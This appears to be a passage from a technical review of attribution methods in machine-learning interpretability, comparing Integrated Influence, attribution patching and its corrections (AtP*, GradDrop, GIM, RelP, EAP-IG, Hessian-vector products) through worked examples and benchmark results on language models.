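score for i = −∫₀¹ ∇f(θ(t)) · H(t)⁻¹Jᵢ(t)(yᵢ − ȳᵢ) dt

By the same argument as for IG, the scores add up to the difference in test loss between the model trained on the actual labels and the one trained on the baseline labels.

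Yang and colleagues show that the influence function is the special case with a single step and baseline labels that make each example's gradient zero. For squared error, these labels are the model's own predictions. In the five-number example, the model predicts 2 for every number, so the influence function measures the effect of changing a 5 to a 2. This change lowers the mean by 0.6, exactly as the influence function estimates, whereas removing the 5 lowers it by 0.75. Changing all five numbers to 2 leaves the mean unchanged, so the influence scores sum to zero. With baseline labels of 0, each 5 would score 1 and each 0 would score 0, for a total of 2.

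The influence function gives no credit to an example the model already fits perfectly. In a regression, zero is the correct estimate of the effect of removing such an example, because the fitted model doesn't change. Yang and colleagues object that the example gets no credit even if similar examples support the same prediction, which is a reasonable objection if the goal is to divide credit.

Their own baseline depends on the test example. They adjust the trained model to do worse on that example while keeping the training loss low, and use the adjusted model's predictions as baseline labels. To save computation, they train for only one epoch at each point along the path, assuming this is enough to reach the new minimum. If it isn't, the derivation and its completeness hold only approximately.

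They tested the method on 5,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits with a four-layer network, using 5,000 retrained models to calculate the LDS.

| Method | LDS on MNIST |
|---|---|
| Integrated Influence | 0.164 |
| TracIn | 0.138 |
| TRAK | 0.112 |
| Influence function | 0.104 |

Integrated Influence did best, but all the scores are low, and the experiment is far smaller than those for MAGIC. TracIn also beat the influence function, another case where leaving out the inverse Hessian did not lower the score. In linear regression with artificial data, the advantage of Integrated Influence over the influence function depended on the noise in the labels. When the training labels had little noise, its LDS was 0.859 and the influence function's was 0.856. When the training labels were noisy and the test labels were not, the scores were 0.768 and 0.423.

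These tests measure the effect of removing examples, while the scores estimate the effect of changing labels. A high LDS is useful evidence that the scores can predict the effect of removals, but it doesn't test their accuracy for label changes. A direct test would retrain the model on the baseline labels and compare the change in test loss with the sum of the scores. Each test example also needs its own baseline and path, so the amount of computation grows with the number of test examples, as it does for MAGIC.

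## Repairing estimates for saturated attention

Attribution patching (AtP), the first-order estimate of activation patching, is least reliable for queries and keys, because they affect the output only through the attention softmax. In the open language model Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues found many important queries and keys that AtP ranked far too low.

### When the gradient misses a query or key

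As explained earlier, when only the key at position j changes, the attention weight on that position, w, is a sigmoid of its score, sⱼ:

w = σ(sⱼ − log Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)), summed over the other positions i

The slope of an attention weight w with respect to its own score is w(1 − w), which is close to zero when w is near 0 or 1. Changing the query changes all of its scores at once, but the gradient with respect to the query is also close to zero if one token already has almost all the weight.

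*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026), a study of interventions that copy a learned part of a model's internal state, calculates how far a score must rise before a small weight α becomes large. The threshold is about log(1/α). A rise of log(1/α) + t brings the weight to at least σ(t), while a rise of log(1/α) − t brings it to only about σ(−t) when α is small. For a weight of 0.001, the threshold is 6.9, so a rise of 4.9 brings the weight to 0.12 and a rise of 8.9 brings it to 0.88. For the larger rise, the first-order estimate of the change in weight is 0.009, about a hundred times too small.

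### Recomputing the attention weights

AtP\*, the improved version of AtP from Kramár and colleagues, recomputes the softmax in the way described earlier. This query-key fix has five steps:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and store its queries, keys and attention weights. Run a backward pass to get the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight.
2. Run the model on the other prompt and store its queries and keys.
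3. For each query, combine the other prompt's query with the original keys, and apply the softmax to get new weights.
4. For each key, replace that key alone and recompute the weights for every query that can attend to it.
5. Multiply each change in weight by the gradient on that weight, and add up the products. For a key, the sum covers all the queries in step 4.

For example, suppose a head attends to two tokens, A and B. The query is (2, 1), and the keys are (2, 1) for A and (0, 1) for B. Without the usual scaling, the scores are 5 and 1, so the attention weights are 0.982 on A and 0.018 on B. Suppose the gradient of the output is 3 with respect to A's weight and 1 with respect to B's. On the other prompt, the query is (0, 1) and A's key is (0, −1).

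| Replaced activation | New scores for A and B | New weights | AtP estimate | Estimate with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key of A | −1, 1 | 0.119, 0.881 | −0.21 | −1.73 |
| Query | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.14 | −0.96 |

With the new key, A's weight falls by 0.863 and B's rises by the same amount, so the estimate is −0.863 × 3 + 0.863 × 1 = −1.73. AtP gives about an eighth of this because it extrapolates from the slope at a weight of 0.982, where the curve is almost flat.

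The corrected estimates are exact only if the output responds linearly to the attention weights. A head's output responds linearly because it is a weighted average of the values. But the layers after it contain normalisation, further attention and curved activation functions, all of which the fix still approximates as linear. Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error in the models they studied to these later layers.

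The neurons in the model's feed-forward layers (MLPs), which alternate with the attention layers, have a similar saturation problem. Kramár and colleagues avoid it by patching each neuron's value after the activation function.

### From cubic to quadratic cost

On a prompt of T tokens, the obvious way to do step 4 is to replace each of T keys and recompute T weights for each of T queries. This takes on the order of T³ operations per head. Kramár and colleagues reduce it to T² by using the fact that when one score changes, all the other weights grow or shrink by the same factor. The new weight on the changed key is

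w′ = σ(log(w/(1 − w)) + change in score)

Let g be the gradient on that weight, and let ḡ be the average of the gradients on all the query's weights, weighted by the original attention. The key's estimated effect through this query is

(w′ − w)/(1 − w) × (g − ḡ)

In the example, log(w/(1 − w)) is 4 and the score changes by −6, so w′ = σ(−2) = 0.119. The average gradient is 2.964, and the formula gives −1.73, as before. This average needs computing only once per query, so each pair of a key and a query takes a fixed number of operations. For 1,024 tokens, this reduces operations by a factor of about a thousand. When w is close to 1, dividing by 1 − w can cause rounding errors, so the published algorithm works with logarithms.

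Recomputing the attention weights for new queries takes about as much computation as attention does in one forward pass, and the fast method for keys takes no more than that. Because a forward pass also computes the MLPs, the whole fix adds less than two forward passes to the two that AtP already needs.

### Effects that cancel

AtP can also miss a component whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. A component affects the model's output directly through its contribution to the stream, and indirectly through the later layers that take the stream as input. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, so the total is 1. If AtP overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, giving −9.9, it estimates the total as 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

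Kramár and colleagues' second correction, GradDrop, computes the AtP estimate once for each layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. It then adds up the absolute values of these estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one.

Suppose the component is in a 36-layer model and its indirect effect runs through a single later layer. Dropping that layer gives an estimate of 10, dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other 34 gives 0.1. The combined estimate is (10 + 34 × 0.1)/35 = 0.38. This is still below the true effect of 1, but it is almost four times the AtP estimate, so a researcher is more likely to check the component by real patching. GradDrop is useful for finding such candidates, but its average of absolute values doesn't give the sign or size of the effect.

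GradDrop adds one backward pass per layer to AtP, or about half as many if the software reuses intermediate results. For the 36-layer model, this means 36 extra backward passes, or the equivalent of 18.5 with reuse.

The evidence that cancellation causes these misses is mixed. Kramár and colleagues examined the three worst misses among neurons that GradDrop corrected on one pair of prompts. For two of these neurons, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, so indirect effects must have cancelled most of it. The third neuron had no direct effect. Its indirect effects may have cancelled one another, but the ratio of direct to total effect can't show this.

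### Results on the Pythia models

Kramár and colleagues tested the corrections on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They patched either single neurons or the queries, keys, values and outputs of attention heads, treating each token position separately. They used five sets of prompts:

- the pair about Barcelona and Beijing described earlier;
- a pair in which the model has to work out who received a drink;
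- a pair of random passages from a large text collection;
- 120 pairs like the second, built from six names;
- 100 pairs that test the choice between "a" and "an".

The output was the log-probability of the correct next token. Each method's score was the number of forward passes it needs to find and verify the K largest effects, divided by the number needed by an oracle that already knows the correct order. This ratio was averaged over K, with more weight on small values, so a perfect score would be 1. The alternatives to AtP were patching components in random order, patching random subsets and patching fixed blocks.

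AtP needed the least searching of these methods, and the corrections reduced the amount further. The paper shows the misses and the relative amounts of searching in charts but gives no counts. In Pythia-12B, on the Barcelona pair, the query-key fix greatly reduced the number of misses among attention components and accounted for most of the improvement there. GradDrop raised the estimates of the neurons AtP had missed most badly. With AtP\*, finding 90% of the important components took far less searching than finding all of them, so the ones it still missed were a small minority. AtP and AtP\* were only somewhat less effective on the random passages.

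GradDrop had a worse average relative cost than the query-key fix alone because it runs its backward passes before any verification. It also helped less over many prompt pairs, since cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompts. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend GradDrop only for single prompt pairs. They recommend AtP with the query-key fix for attention components over many pairs.

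Kramár and colleagues did not measure how close the estimates were in size to the exact effects. The corrections may also work less well for patching in the opposite direction, which runs the model on the other prompt and inserts an activation from the original one. On the 120 pairs of names, AtP\* did noticeably worse in this direction, and the researchers could not explain why.

### Redundant tokens and GIM

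A gradient can also vanish when the attention weights are far from 0 and 1. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) give an example with three tokens whose weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and whose values are 1, 1 and 0. If the first token's score falls, its weight moves to the second token, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. The output falls only if both scores fall. They call this effect attention self-repair.

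The gradient is correct here for anyone who wants to predict activation patching, because changing either score alone has no effect. The query-key fix also gives zero. Edin and colleagues want to estimate the effect of changing several scores together, and their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), makes three changes to the backward pass:

- **Softmax temperature:** it divides the attention scores by 2 before calculating the softmax gradient, which makes the weights more even.
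- **Normalisation:** it treats the factor by which each normalisation layer rescales its input as a constant.
- **Products:** it halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two activations, such as a query and a key.

Suppose the three scores are 6, 6 and 0, and the first two fall to 0 together. The output falls by 0.33. The ordinary gradient predicts a fall of only 0.007, because the third token's weight is 0.001. A temperature of 2 in the backward pass raises this weight to 0.024, which raises the predicted fall to at most 0.14. This is much closer to the true fall, but still less than half of it.

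The rule for products is right when a component affects both factors equally. In Edin and colleagues' example, an input of 3 gives a query of 12 and a key of 15, whose product is 180. Setting the input to 0 removes all 180, but the gradient predicts a drop of 360 because it counts the full 180 once through the query and again through the key. Halving corrects this. But for a component that affects only the query, the original gradient is exact, and halving it gives only half the true effect. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is too coarse in such cases.

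They found self-repair in every input they examined, averaging 65 to 1,200 cases per input depending on the model and dataset. Their higher-temperature gradient also came closer than the ordinary gradient to the measured effect of removing the two largest attention scores together.

The main test used the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests how well methods find circuits, the parts of a model responsible for a task. The benchmark keeps the highest-scoring connections between components, replaces the values of the rest with those from another prompt, and measures what share of the full model's performance remains. The final score averages this share over circuits of different sizes. It can exceed 1, because leaving out connections that favour the wrong answer can make a circuit outperform the full model.

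GIM averaged 2.13 over eleven combinations of task and model. A version of AtP for connections scored 0.93, and the best of its variants with integrated gradients scored 1.56. GIM takes about as much computation as the AtP version. On a second measure, where circuits score best by matching the full model instead of outperforming it, GIM did only about as well as the methods that use integrated gradients.

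These scores do not measure how accurately a method estimates the effect of a single change. For three of the eleven combinations, the benchmark results include exact patching of each connection, which scored 2.30, 1.21 and 0.85, while GIM scored 2.24, 2.02 and 2.47. A method that estimated each connection's individual effect perfectly would have scored no better than exact patching, so GIM's higher scores on the last two must come from estimating something else, such as how connections act together.

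The softmax temperature change may contribute little to GIM's success. Edin and colleagues tested this by attributing outputs to input tokens and measuring how far the output fell as they removed the highest-scoring tokens. Averaged over six datasets and five models, the full method scored 0.67, compared with 0.66 without the temperature change, 0.55 without the normalisation change and 0.36 without the halving. They did not repeat this test on circuits, where the temperature change might matter more.

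### RelP

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) estimates the results of activation patching on single components, as AtP does, but replaces AtP's gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for attributing outputs to input features. Like GIM, RelP holds the normalisation factor constant and, in models whose MLPs contain certain products, halves the gradient at those products.

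RelP also changes how the backward pass treats activation functions. GELU, a common one, multiplies its input z by a factor Φ(z) that rises from 0 to 1 as z increases. RelP holds this factor constant, so the backward pass uses GELU(z)/z instead of GELU's derivative at z. This ratio is the secant slope between 0 and z, so it gives the exact change in GELU's output when z is replaced with 0, but only an approximation when z is replaced with a different value from another prompt.

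A comparison of AtP and RelP with exact patching used 100 pairs of prompts about who received an object. The table gives Pearson correlations for four of the eight models, with AtP first and RelP second.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
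| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

RelP had a higher correlation than AtP in 23 of the 24 comparisons across eight models, with the same number of forward and backward passes. The improvement was very large for MLP outputs in the GPT-2 models. But the correlations for Qwen2-7B were modest, and even highly correlated estimates can be the wrong size. In a separate test on Pythia-70M, RelP found circuits about as good as those from integrated gradients with ten steps.

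Holding the normalisation factor constant may explain part of the improvement. Kramár and colleagues analysed a simple model that only rescales a vector to length 1, and found that holding the factor constant gives the exact answer if the new vector has the same length as the old one, even if it points in a very different direction. For small changes, the ordinary gradient is often more accurate, but patching the residual stream usually makes large changes because it can replace nearly all the information at a position.

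RelP does not correct for saturated attention. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the ordinary softmax gradient and did not test queries or keys. RelP's high correlations elsewhere are still plausible, because changes in attention weights seem to carry only a small part of the effect of most residual-stream patches. Tanyel and Ayvaz replaced the whole residual-stream state at 18,221 locations in six small models. When they held all later attention weights fixed, 90% of the summed effect remained. Holding the weights fixed would remove the entire effect of patching a query or key.

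## Applying path and curvature corrections to activations

The query-key fix, GIM and RelP each change how the backward pass treats particular operations, such as softmax or normalisation. Averaging gradients along a path and adding a curvature term instead use only the model's output and its derivatives, so they work for any activation. Their main use so far has been finding circuits, and that work began with a method that makes no correction.

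### Edge attribution patching

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) extended attribution patching (AtP) from components to edges, the connections that carry one component's output to a later component. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores an edge by multiplying the change in the earlier component's output by the gradient at the later component's input. Two forward passes and one backward pass give a score for every edge. The edges with the largest absolute scores, averaged over many prompt pairs, form the circuit.

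Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC) tests edges by real activation patching and removes those that make little difference. Earlier researchers had traced a circuit by hand for each of three tasks: working out who received an object, completing the documentation of a Python function, and naming a year later than a given one. EAP matched these circuits better than ACDC did on two of the three tasks, and it used far less computation.

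This is surprising because EAP's estimates were poor. On the Python task, Syed and colleagues compared them with activation patching and found an R² of 0.27, or a correlation of about 0.52. They also fitted a line with a slope of 0.531 and concluded that AtP makes effects look about twice as important as they are. But we would expect a slope near one half from noisy estimates even if they were the right size overall, because the slope of a least-squares line equals the correlation when both sets of scores have the same spread.

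Some estimates were clearly too large. For the worst outliers, Syed and colleagues moved the activation gradually from its original value to its value on the other prompt. The output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so extrapolating from the initial slope overestimated the total change.

Noisy scores can still be used to find a useful circuit if they separate important edges from unimportant ones. On the task about who received an object, only six edges outside the hand-traced circuit had scores beyond ±0.25. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-traced circuits are imperfect, so agreement with them is a rough test. On the Python task, running ACDC on the edges EAP kept gave better results than EAP alone.

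EAP fails completely with KL divergence, a common measure of how far the patched model's output probabilities are from the original ones. "Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability", which introduced ACDC, recommends this measure. KL divergence is zero when nothing has changed and can't be negative, so it is at its minimum on the original run. Every gradient there is zero, and EAP therefore gives every edge a score of zero. Either correction can recover information that EAP misses, because the curvature term is the largest part of a small effect and gradients further along the path are no longer zero.

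### Integrated gradients for neurons and edges

Integrated gradients (IG) needs some adaptation for activations, because the activations themselves depend on the input. Write the model as G(H(x)), where H computes the neurons in one layer and G computes the output from them. As the input moves along a straight path from baseline to actual input, each neuron follows its own path, which may be curved or even reverse direction. The neuron's score, called its conductance, is

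∫₀¹ ∂G/∂Hⱼ × dHⱼ/dt dt

By the chain rule, the conductances of all the neurons in a layer add up to the total change in output.

Lundstrom and colleagues tested conductance by setting neurons to zero in ResNet-152, an image classifier. In a convolutional layer, removing the neurons with the highest average conductance first quickly destroyed the model's accuracy, while removing the lowest first generally preserved it better than random removal. In a layer near the output, the order made little difference. These tests remove many neurons together and use only their ranking, so they don't show whether any one score is the right size.

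Hanna and colleagues introduced a simpler version for edges, EAP-IG, in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024). It keeps EAP's formula but replaces the single gradient with an average over inputs between the two prompts:

score = (change in the earlier component's output) · (average gradient at the later component's input)

The intermediate inputs are blends of the prompts' token embeddings. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that their purpose is to avoid relying on a single gradient that may be near zero. Zhang and Wang describe another version that interpolates the activations of all components together.

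To see how these methods differ, suppose two neurons have values h₁ = x and h₂ = x², and the output is h₁h₂. The value of x is 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the other.

| Method | Score for h₁ | Score for h₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact effect of patching one neuron | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| AtP | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Conductance | −⅓ | −⅔ | −1 |
| IG with inputs interpolated, as in EAP-IG | −⅓ | −½ | −⅚ |
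| IG with activations interpolated together | −½ | −½ | −1 |

The output falls by 1 when both neurons change, so conductance and the version that interpolates activations are complete. The version that interpolates inputs is not complete, because it multiplies an average gradient by the neuron's total change even though the neuron changes at a varying rate. AtP is exact for single patches here because neither neuron saturates. EAP-IG can therefore correct an estimate that saturation has made too small, but it also includes the effects of other components changing at the same time.

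The choice of points along the path also affects accuracy. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) notes that the original EAP-IG code takes the gradient at the end of each interval, and instead uses the midpoint rule, which is more accurate and needs no extra computation. EAP-GP (2025), a later variant, also aims to reduce saturation, and Zhang and Wang list it among the methods that improve on EAP's circuits. All these methods still need a second prompt for comparison. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that such prompts are feasible to write for template-based tasks but much harder for natural text or multi-step behaviour.

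### One path for all heads, or one for each

With ten steps, EAP-IG takes ten forward and ten backward passes per prompt pair, regardless of how many components the model has. But to estimate the effect of patching a single attention head, we have to move that head's activation while keeping the others at their original values, so each head needs its own passes. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so ten steps per head take 10,240 forward and 10,240 backward passes per prompt pair.

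Activation patching computes the same 1,024 effects exactly with 1,024 forward passes, so separate paths save no computation. Zhang and Wang use separate paths as a benchmark for other approximations.

### Adding curvature with Hessian-vector products

Zhang and Wang correct AtP by adding the curvature term, which they compute from a Hessian-vector product (HVP) using a second backward pass. Their multi-step version, described earlier, recomputes the gradient and the HVP at several points along the change.

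They tested the method on heads in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. In the names task, the model has to work out who received an object, and the second prompt swaps a name. In the facts and years tasks, the second prompt has a random token in one position. The table gives the top-5 relative error (defined earlier) in percent and the number of backward passes per head and prompt.

| Model and task | AtP (1 pass) | One HVP (2) | Five HVP steps (10) | IG, ten steps (10) |
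|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| GPT-2, years | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.80 | 5.69 | 2.94 | 3.16 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | – |

One HVP reduced the error in 13 of the 14 reported combinations of model and task. The exception was Pythia-410M on the names task, where the correction overshot and more than doubled the error. Dividing the change into five steps fixed the overshoot. With Llama-3.1-8B, five steps removed 82% of AtP's error on the names task but only about 8% on the facts task.

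With equal computation, the five-step method and IG were statistically tied in seven of nine comparisons. The five-step method won the other two, both on names, by 0.34 and 0.22 percentage points. Zhang and Wang say that their method can beat IG with 3.5 times less computation. They base this on Pythia-410M, where the error was 18.03% with five HVP steps and 18.47% with 35 steps of IG. But IG with ten steps had a lower error than both, 17.26%, so the comparison doesn't show that their method saves computation.

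The results for Pythia-410M also reveal a problem with the measurements. IG along a separate path for each head should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, yet its error was higher with 35 steps than with ten. On facts, the two corrections agreed to within half a percentage point on all three smaller models that Zhang and Wang tested, but their errors were between 32% and 64%. Two ways of approximating the same integral are unlikely to agree so closely if neither is near its value. The estimates and the patching experiments may therefore have measured slightly different changes. Zhang and Wang treat IG as the limit of achievable accuracy and do not explain the remaining error.

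### How much computation an HVP takes

Zhang and Wang call IG infeasible for models with 8 billion parameters or more, at about 25 GPU-days per task. They report 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours for one HVP. By their own count, however, ten IG steps take as many backward passes as five HVP steps, and they ran the five-step HVP method on all four tasks with these larger models. Multiplying the times for one HVP by five gives 12 GPU-hours to six GPU-days for either five HVP steps or ten IG steps.

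They also give two different figures for the compute an HVP needs. In the main comparison it takes two backward passes for each head, but in their appendix it takes two per prompt for all heads together. The second calculation needs much less compute but, as explained earlier, it adds interactions between heads to each head's correction. In the two-neuron example, it would change AtP's correct estimates from −1 to −½.

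Correcting a single head's estimate is usually more accurate than AtP, but each head needs its own HVP, which requires more computation than patching the head and measuring the exact effect. This makes the correction hard to justify as a way of saving computation. Zhang and Wang had to patch every head anyway to calculate their errors.

### Whether the error starts at the patched component

Zhang and Wang attribute most of AtP's error to the network after the patched component. Their main evidence comes from neurons in the feed-forward layers. The curvature of the output with respect to a neuron's input was 2 to 66 times as large as the second derivative of the neuron's activation function, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Using the second derivative to correct AtP produced errors above 750%.

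This comparison leaves out part of the local effect. Let z be the neuron's input, h = φ(z) its output after the activation function φ, and M the model's output. By the chain rule,

d²M/dz² = M′(h) φ″(z) + M″(h) φ′(z)²

The first term is the curvature of the activation function, φ″(z), multiplied by M′(h), which measures how strongly the model's output depends on the neuron. The second is the curvature of the rest of the network. Zhang and Wang used φ″(z) without the factor M′(h), which differs in size and sign from neuron to neuron, so a low correlation is unsurprising even if most of the curvature is local.

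Their other results give a better test. Replacing a neuron's input with its value from another prompt also replaces its output, so the exact effect of patching is the same for either one, but AtP's errors for the two are very different. The table shows the median relative error for two models.

| Model | AtP on the neuron's input | One HVP on the neuron's input | AtP on the neuron's output |
|---|---|---|---|
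| Pythia-410M | 35.2% | 11.7% | 4.3% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 35.4% | 15.6% | 6.2% |

Using the neuron's output is a simple form of exact recomputation, because the run on the other prompt has already applied the activation function. It has less than half the error of the HVP and takes no extra computation. For these neurons, most of the error comes from the patched component.

The argument holds for attention head outputs. A head's output enters the residual stream linearly, so any curvature must come from later operations. One HVP reduced the median error for heads from 4.1% to 1.1% in Pythia-410M and from 5.4% to 0.5% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. These medians are far lower than the errors on the five most important heads because most heads have small effects.

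The argument has not been tested for queries and keys. Zhang and Wang left AtP\* out of their main comparison because it works on different units. In a smaller test on heads in Pythia-410M, they report errors of 4.4% for AtP, 2.9% for AtP\*, 2.6% for GIM and 1.0% for one HVP. But they wrote their own version of AtP\*, which they describe as making the softmax linear, whereas the query-key fix of Kramár and colleagues recomputes the softmax exactly. Zhang and Wang also patched each head's output, which comes after the softmax, so that fix would have nothing to correct. A fair test would patch queries and keys separately, as Kramár and colleagues did.

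### Taking one gradient at the midpoint

A single gradient can also account for curvature if we take it halfway through the change. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this for patches that replace the whole residual-stream state at one location. They measured how much each patch changed the logit difference between two answers.

They first tested the last state before the output, where replacing the state has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole prompt. Most of their test sets contained every pair of prompts in both directions. Averaging the starting gradients over both directions gives the trapezoid rule, which already includes the curvature term. The midpoint rule's error should be half as large as the trapezoid rule's and opposite in sign. The signs were opposite in 880 of 882 cases, and the median ratio of midpoint error to trapezoid error was −0.52. Simpson's rule, which adds one third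 of the trapezoid estimate to two thirds of the midpoint estimate, was more accurate than either in all but three tasks.

In six small models, the midpoint estimate was closer to the exact effect than the estimate from the starting gradient at 79% to 86% of locations, depending on the model. The median ratio of the midpoint estimate to the exact effect was between 1.01 and 1.03.

Measuring the effect of replacing one whole state takes only a forward pass, so the midpoint gradient is useful mainly for dividing that effect among parts of the state. It is less accurate for each part. If δ is the whole change and v is one part of it, the midpoint estimate leaves out the second-order term

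½ vᵀH(v − δ)

This is zero when v = δ but generally not when v is smaller. The starting gradient leaves out ½ vᵀHv, which shrinks with the square of v's size, so it is negligible for small parts. The midpoint gradient is therefore better for the whole state, and the starting gradient is better for the separate effect of a small part.

Zhang and Wang's results for individual features are consistent with this. They applied sparse autoencoders to two layers of GPT-2, which breaks each state down into many features with only a few active at once. Across about 2,500 features per layer, the correlation between AtP and exact patching was at least 0.9996. An HVP reduced the average error by more than 80%, but the error was already small.

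### Single effects and whole circuits

Better estimates of individual effects don't necessarily change the ranking much. In GPT-2, one HVP left the Kendall correlation with activation patching almost unchanged, moving it from 0.568 to 0.567 on the names task and from 0.687 to 0.689 on the years task. The correction did help with some important heads. On the names task, the head that AtP had ranked 27th moved up to 12th, closer to its true rank of 7th, though its estimated effect was still only about half the exact one. On the years task, five HVP steps raised the share of the five most important heads found from 70.1% with AtP to 83.2%.

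Zhang and Wang also tested circuits on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Edin and colleagues used for GIM. For this test, they calculated the HVP scores for each edge separately. Higher scores are better.

| Model and task | EAP | EAP-IG, inputs | One HVP | Five HVP steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 1.19 | 1.83 | 2.11 | 2.24 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, names | 0.27 | 1.64 | 1.57 | 1.76 |
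| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.86 | 1.15 | 0.95 | 1.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 1.28 | 3.29 | 1.35 | 2.15 |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 1.47 | 1.58 | 1.80 | 1.97 |
| Gemma-2-2B, science questions | 1.43 | 1.60 | 1.76 | 1.94 |
| Average | 1.08 | 1.85 | 1.59 | 1.90 |

Five HVP steps beat EAP-IG in five of the six settings, but their average is only slightly better because EAP-IG did much better on names with Gemma-2-2B. On MIB's second measure, which is higher when circuits match the full model's behaviour more closely, five HVP steps beat both EAP and EAP-IG in five settings. EAP-IG did better than EAP with GPT-2 and Qwen, but worse on all three Gemma tasks.

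EAP-IG takes far less computation than running HVP steps separately for each edge. On GPT-2, it took 4.9 seconds for 100 examples, compared with 1.6 seconds for EAP. The model has 32,491 edges, so five HVP steps for each edge would take about 325,000 backward passes per prompt pair. Zhang and Wang report only 4.5 seconds for five HVP steps, which must refer to the joint calculation, not the separate scores in the table. Patching every edge exactly would take about 32,000 forward passes per prompt pair. When exact patching would take too long to find a circuit, EAP-IG offers most of the average improvement for about three times the computing time of EAP.

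A good circuit score is also only weak evidence that a method estimates single effects accurately. GIM did very well on MIB, but Zhang and Wang found it significantly less accurate than AtP for single heads on 12 of 13 tasks.

Small differences between circuit scores may not be reliable either. Zhang and Wang cite Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2026), who found that EAP-IG's results can be unstable when the prompts or the method's settings change. Anyone using EAP-IG to claim that an edge belongs to a circuit should therefore repeat the calculation with different prompts and numbers of steps.

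## Deciding which activation estimates to correct and which to measure exactly

Zhang, Zheng and Wang measured 0.13 seconds per Hessian-vector product (HVP) and 0.009 seconds per patch on attention heads in Qwen3-8B. At those speeds, correcting one head with its own HVP would take as long as patching about 15 heads exactly, partly because they ran the patches 16 at a time and the HVPs one by one. With a fixed compute budget, the main decisions are therefore which components to patch and what to do with the estimates for the rest.

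We can sometimes patch everything exactly. Nanda considers this practical for small models and for coarse components, such as the whole residual stream at one position, but impractical for single neurons or pairs of heads. Kramár and colleagues also tend to favour exact patching for whole layers, because the effects of larger changes are less linear. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of why language models make mistakes in closing brackets, first tried edge attribution patching, but the resulting circuits did not reproduce the model's behaviour well enough. The researchers then patched attention heads exactly, and reduced computation by keeping every feed-forward layer in the circuit without testing it.

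### Patching from the top of the ranking

When there are too many components to patch them all, Kramár and colleagues rank them by the absolute value of their AtP or AtP\* estimates, then patch them one at a time, starting with the largest.

With several prompt pairs, they average the absolute values of the estimates. Otherwise, a component with estimates of 2 on one pair and −2 on another would average zero and rank at the bottom.

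To look for important components that the estimates ranked too low, Kramár and colleagues patch many components at once:

1. Draw a random subset of the components, including each with a small probability p. They tried 1% and 3%.
2. Patch the whole subset together and measure the change in output.
3. Repeat this many times. For each component, take the average effect of the subsets that include it and subtract the average effect of those that don't.
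4. Take the absolute value of each difference and add a margin for sampling error. The largest result among the components outside the verified list is an upper bound on the effects the list has missed.

Suppose we patch 10,000 subsets with p = 3%, so each component appears in about 300 of them. If the effects of the subsets have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of each difference is about 0.029, and the margin for 99% confidence is 0.07. If the largest difference outside the list is 0.10, we can be 99% confident that no unlisted component has an effect above 0.17. Every subset provides information about every component, so the same 10,000 forward passes can test a million neurons.

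The test assumes the components' effects are roughly additive. If components interact in pairs, the difference for a component is off by p times the sum of its interactions with all the others. A smaller p reduces this bias, but each component then appears in fewer subsets, so the test needs more forward passes. The margin also assumes the subsets' effects are roughly normally distributed. Kramár and colleagues found this tended to be true, and suggest bootstrapping, which resamples the measurements, as a more reliable but slower alternative.

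They applied the test to components outside AtP\*'s top 1,024. In one case, the bound fell to the size of the largest real miss fairly early. In another, there was no large miss, and the bound kept falling as they added subsets. The test saves even more compute on a set of prompts, because each subset uses one randomly chosen prompt pair, while verification patches each component on every pair. But it then bounds a component's average effect, so a component that raises the output on some prompts and lowers it on others can still go undetected.

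### Flagging unreliable estimates by their curvature

Instead of patching the largest estimates, we could look for the least reliable ones. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score for this purpose:

score = |curvature term| ÷ |first-order estimate|

Despite the score's name, a high value means the estimate is unreliable. A score of 1 means the curvature term is as large as the estimate, so adding it could double the estimate or cancel it. If the terms beyond second order are small, the score approximates the error as a fraction of the estimate.

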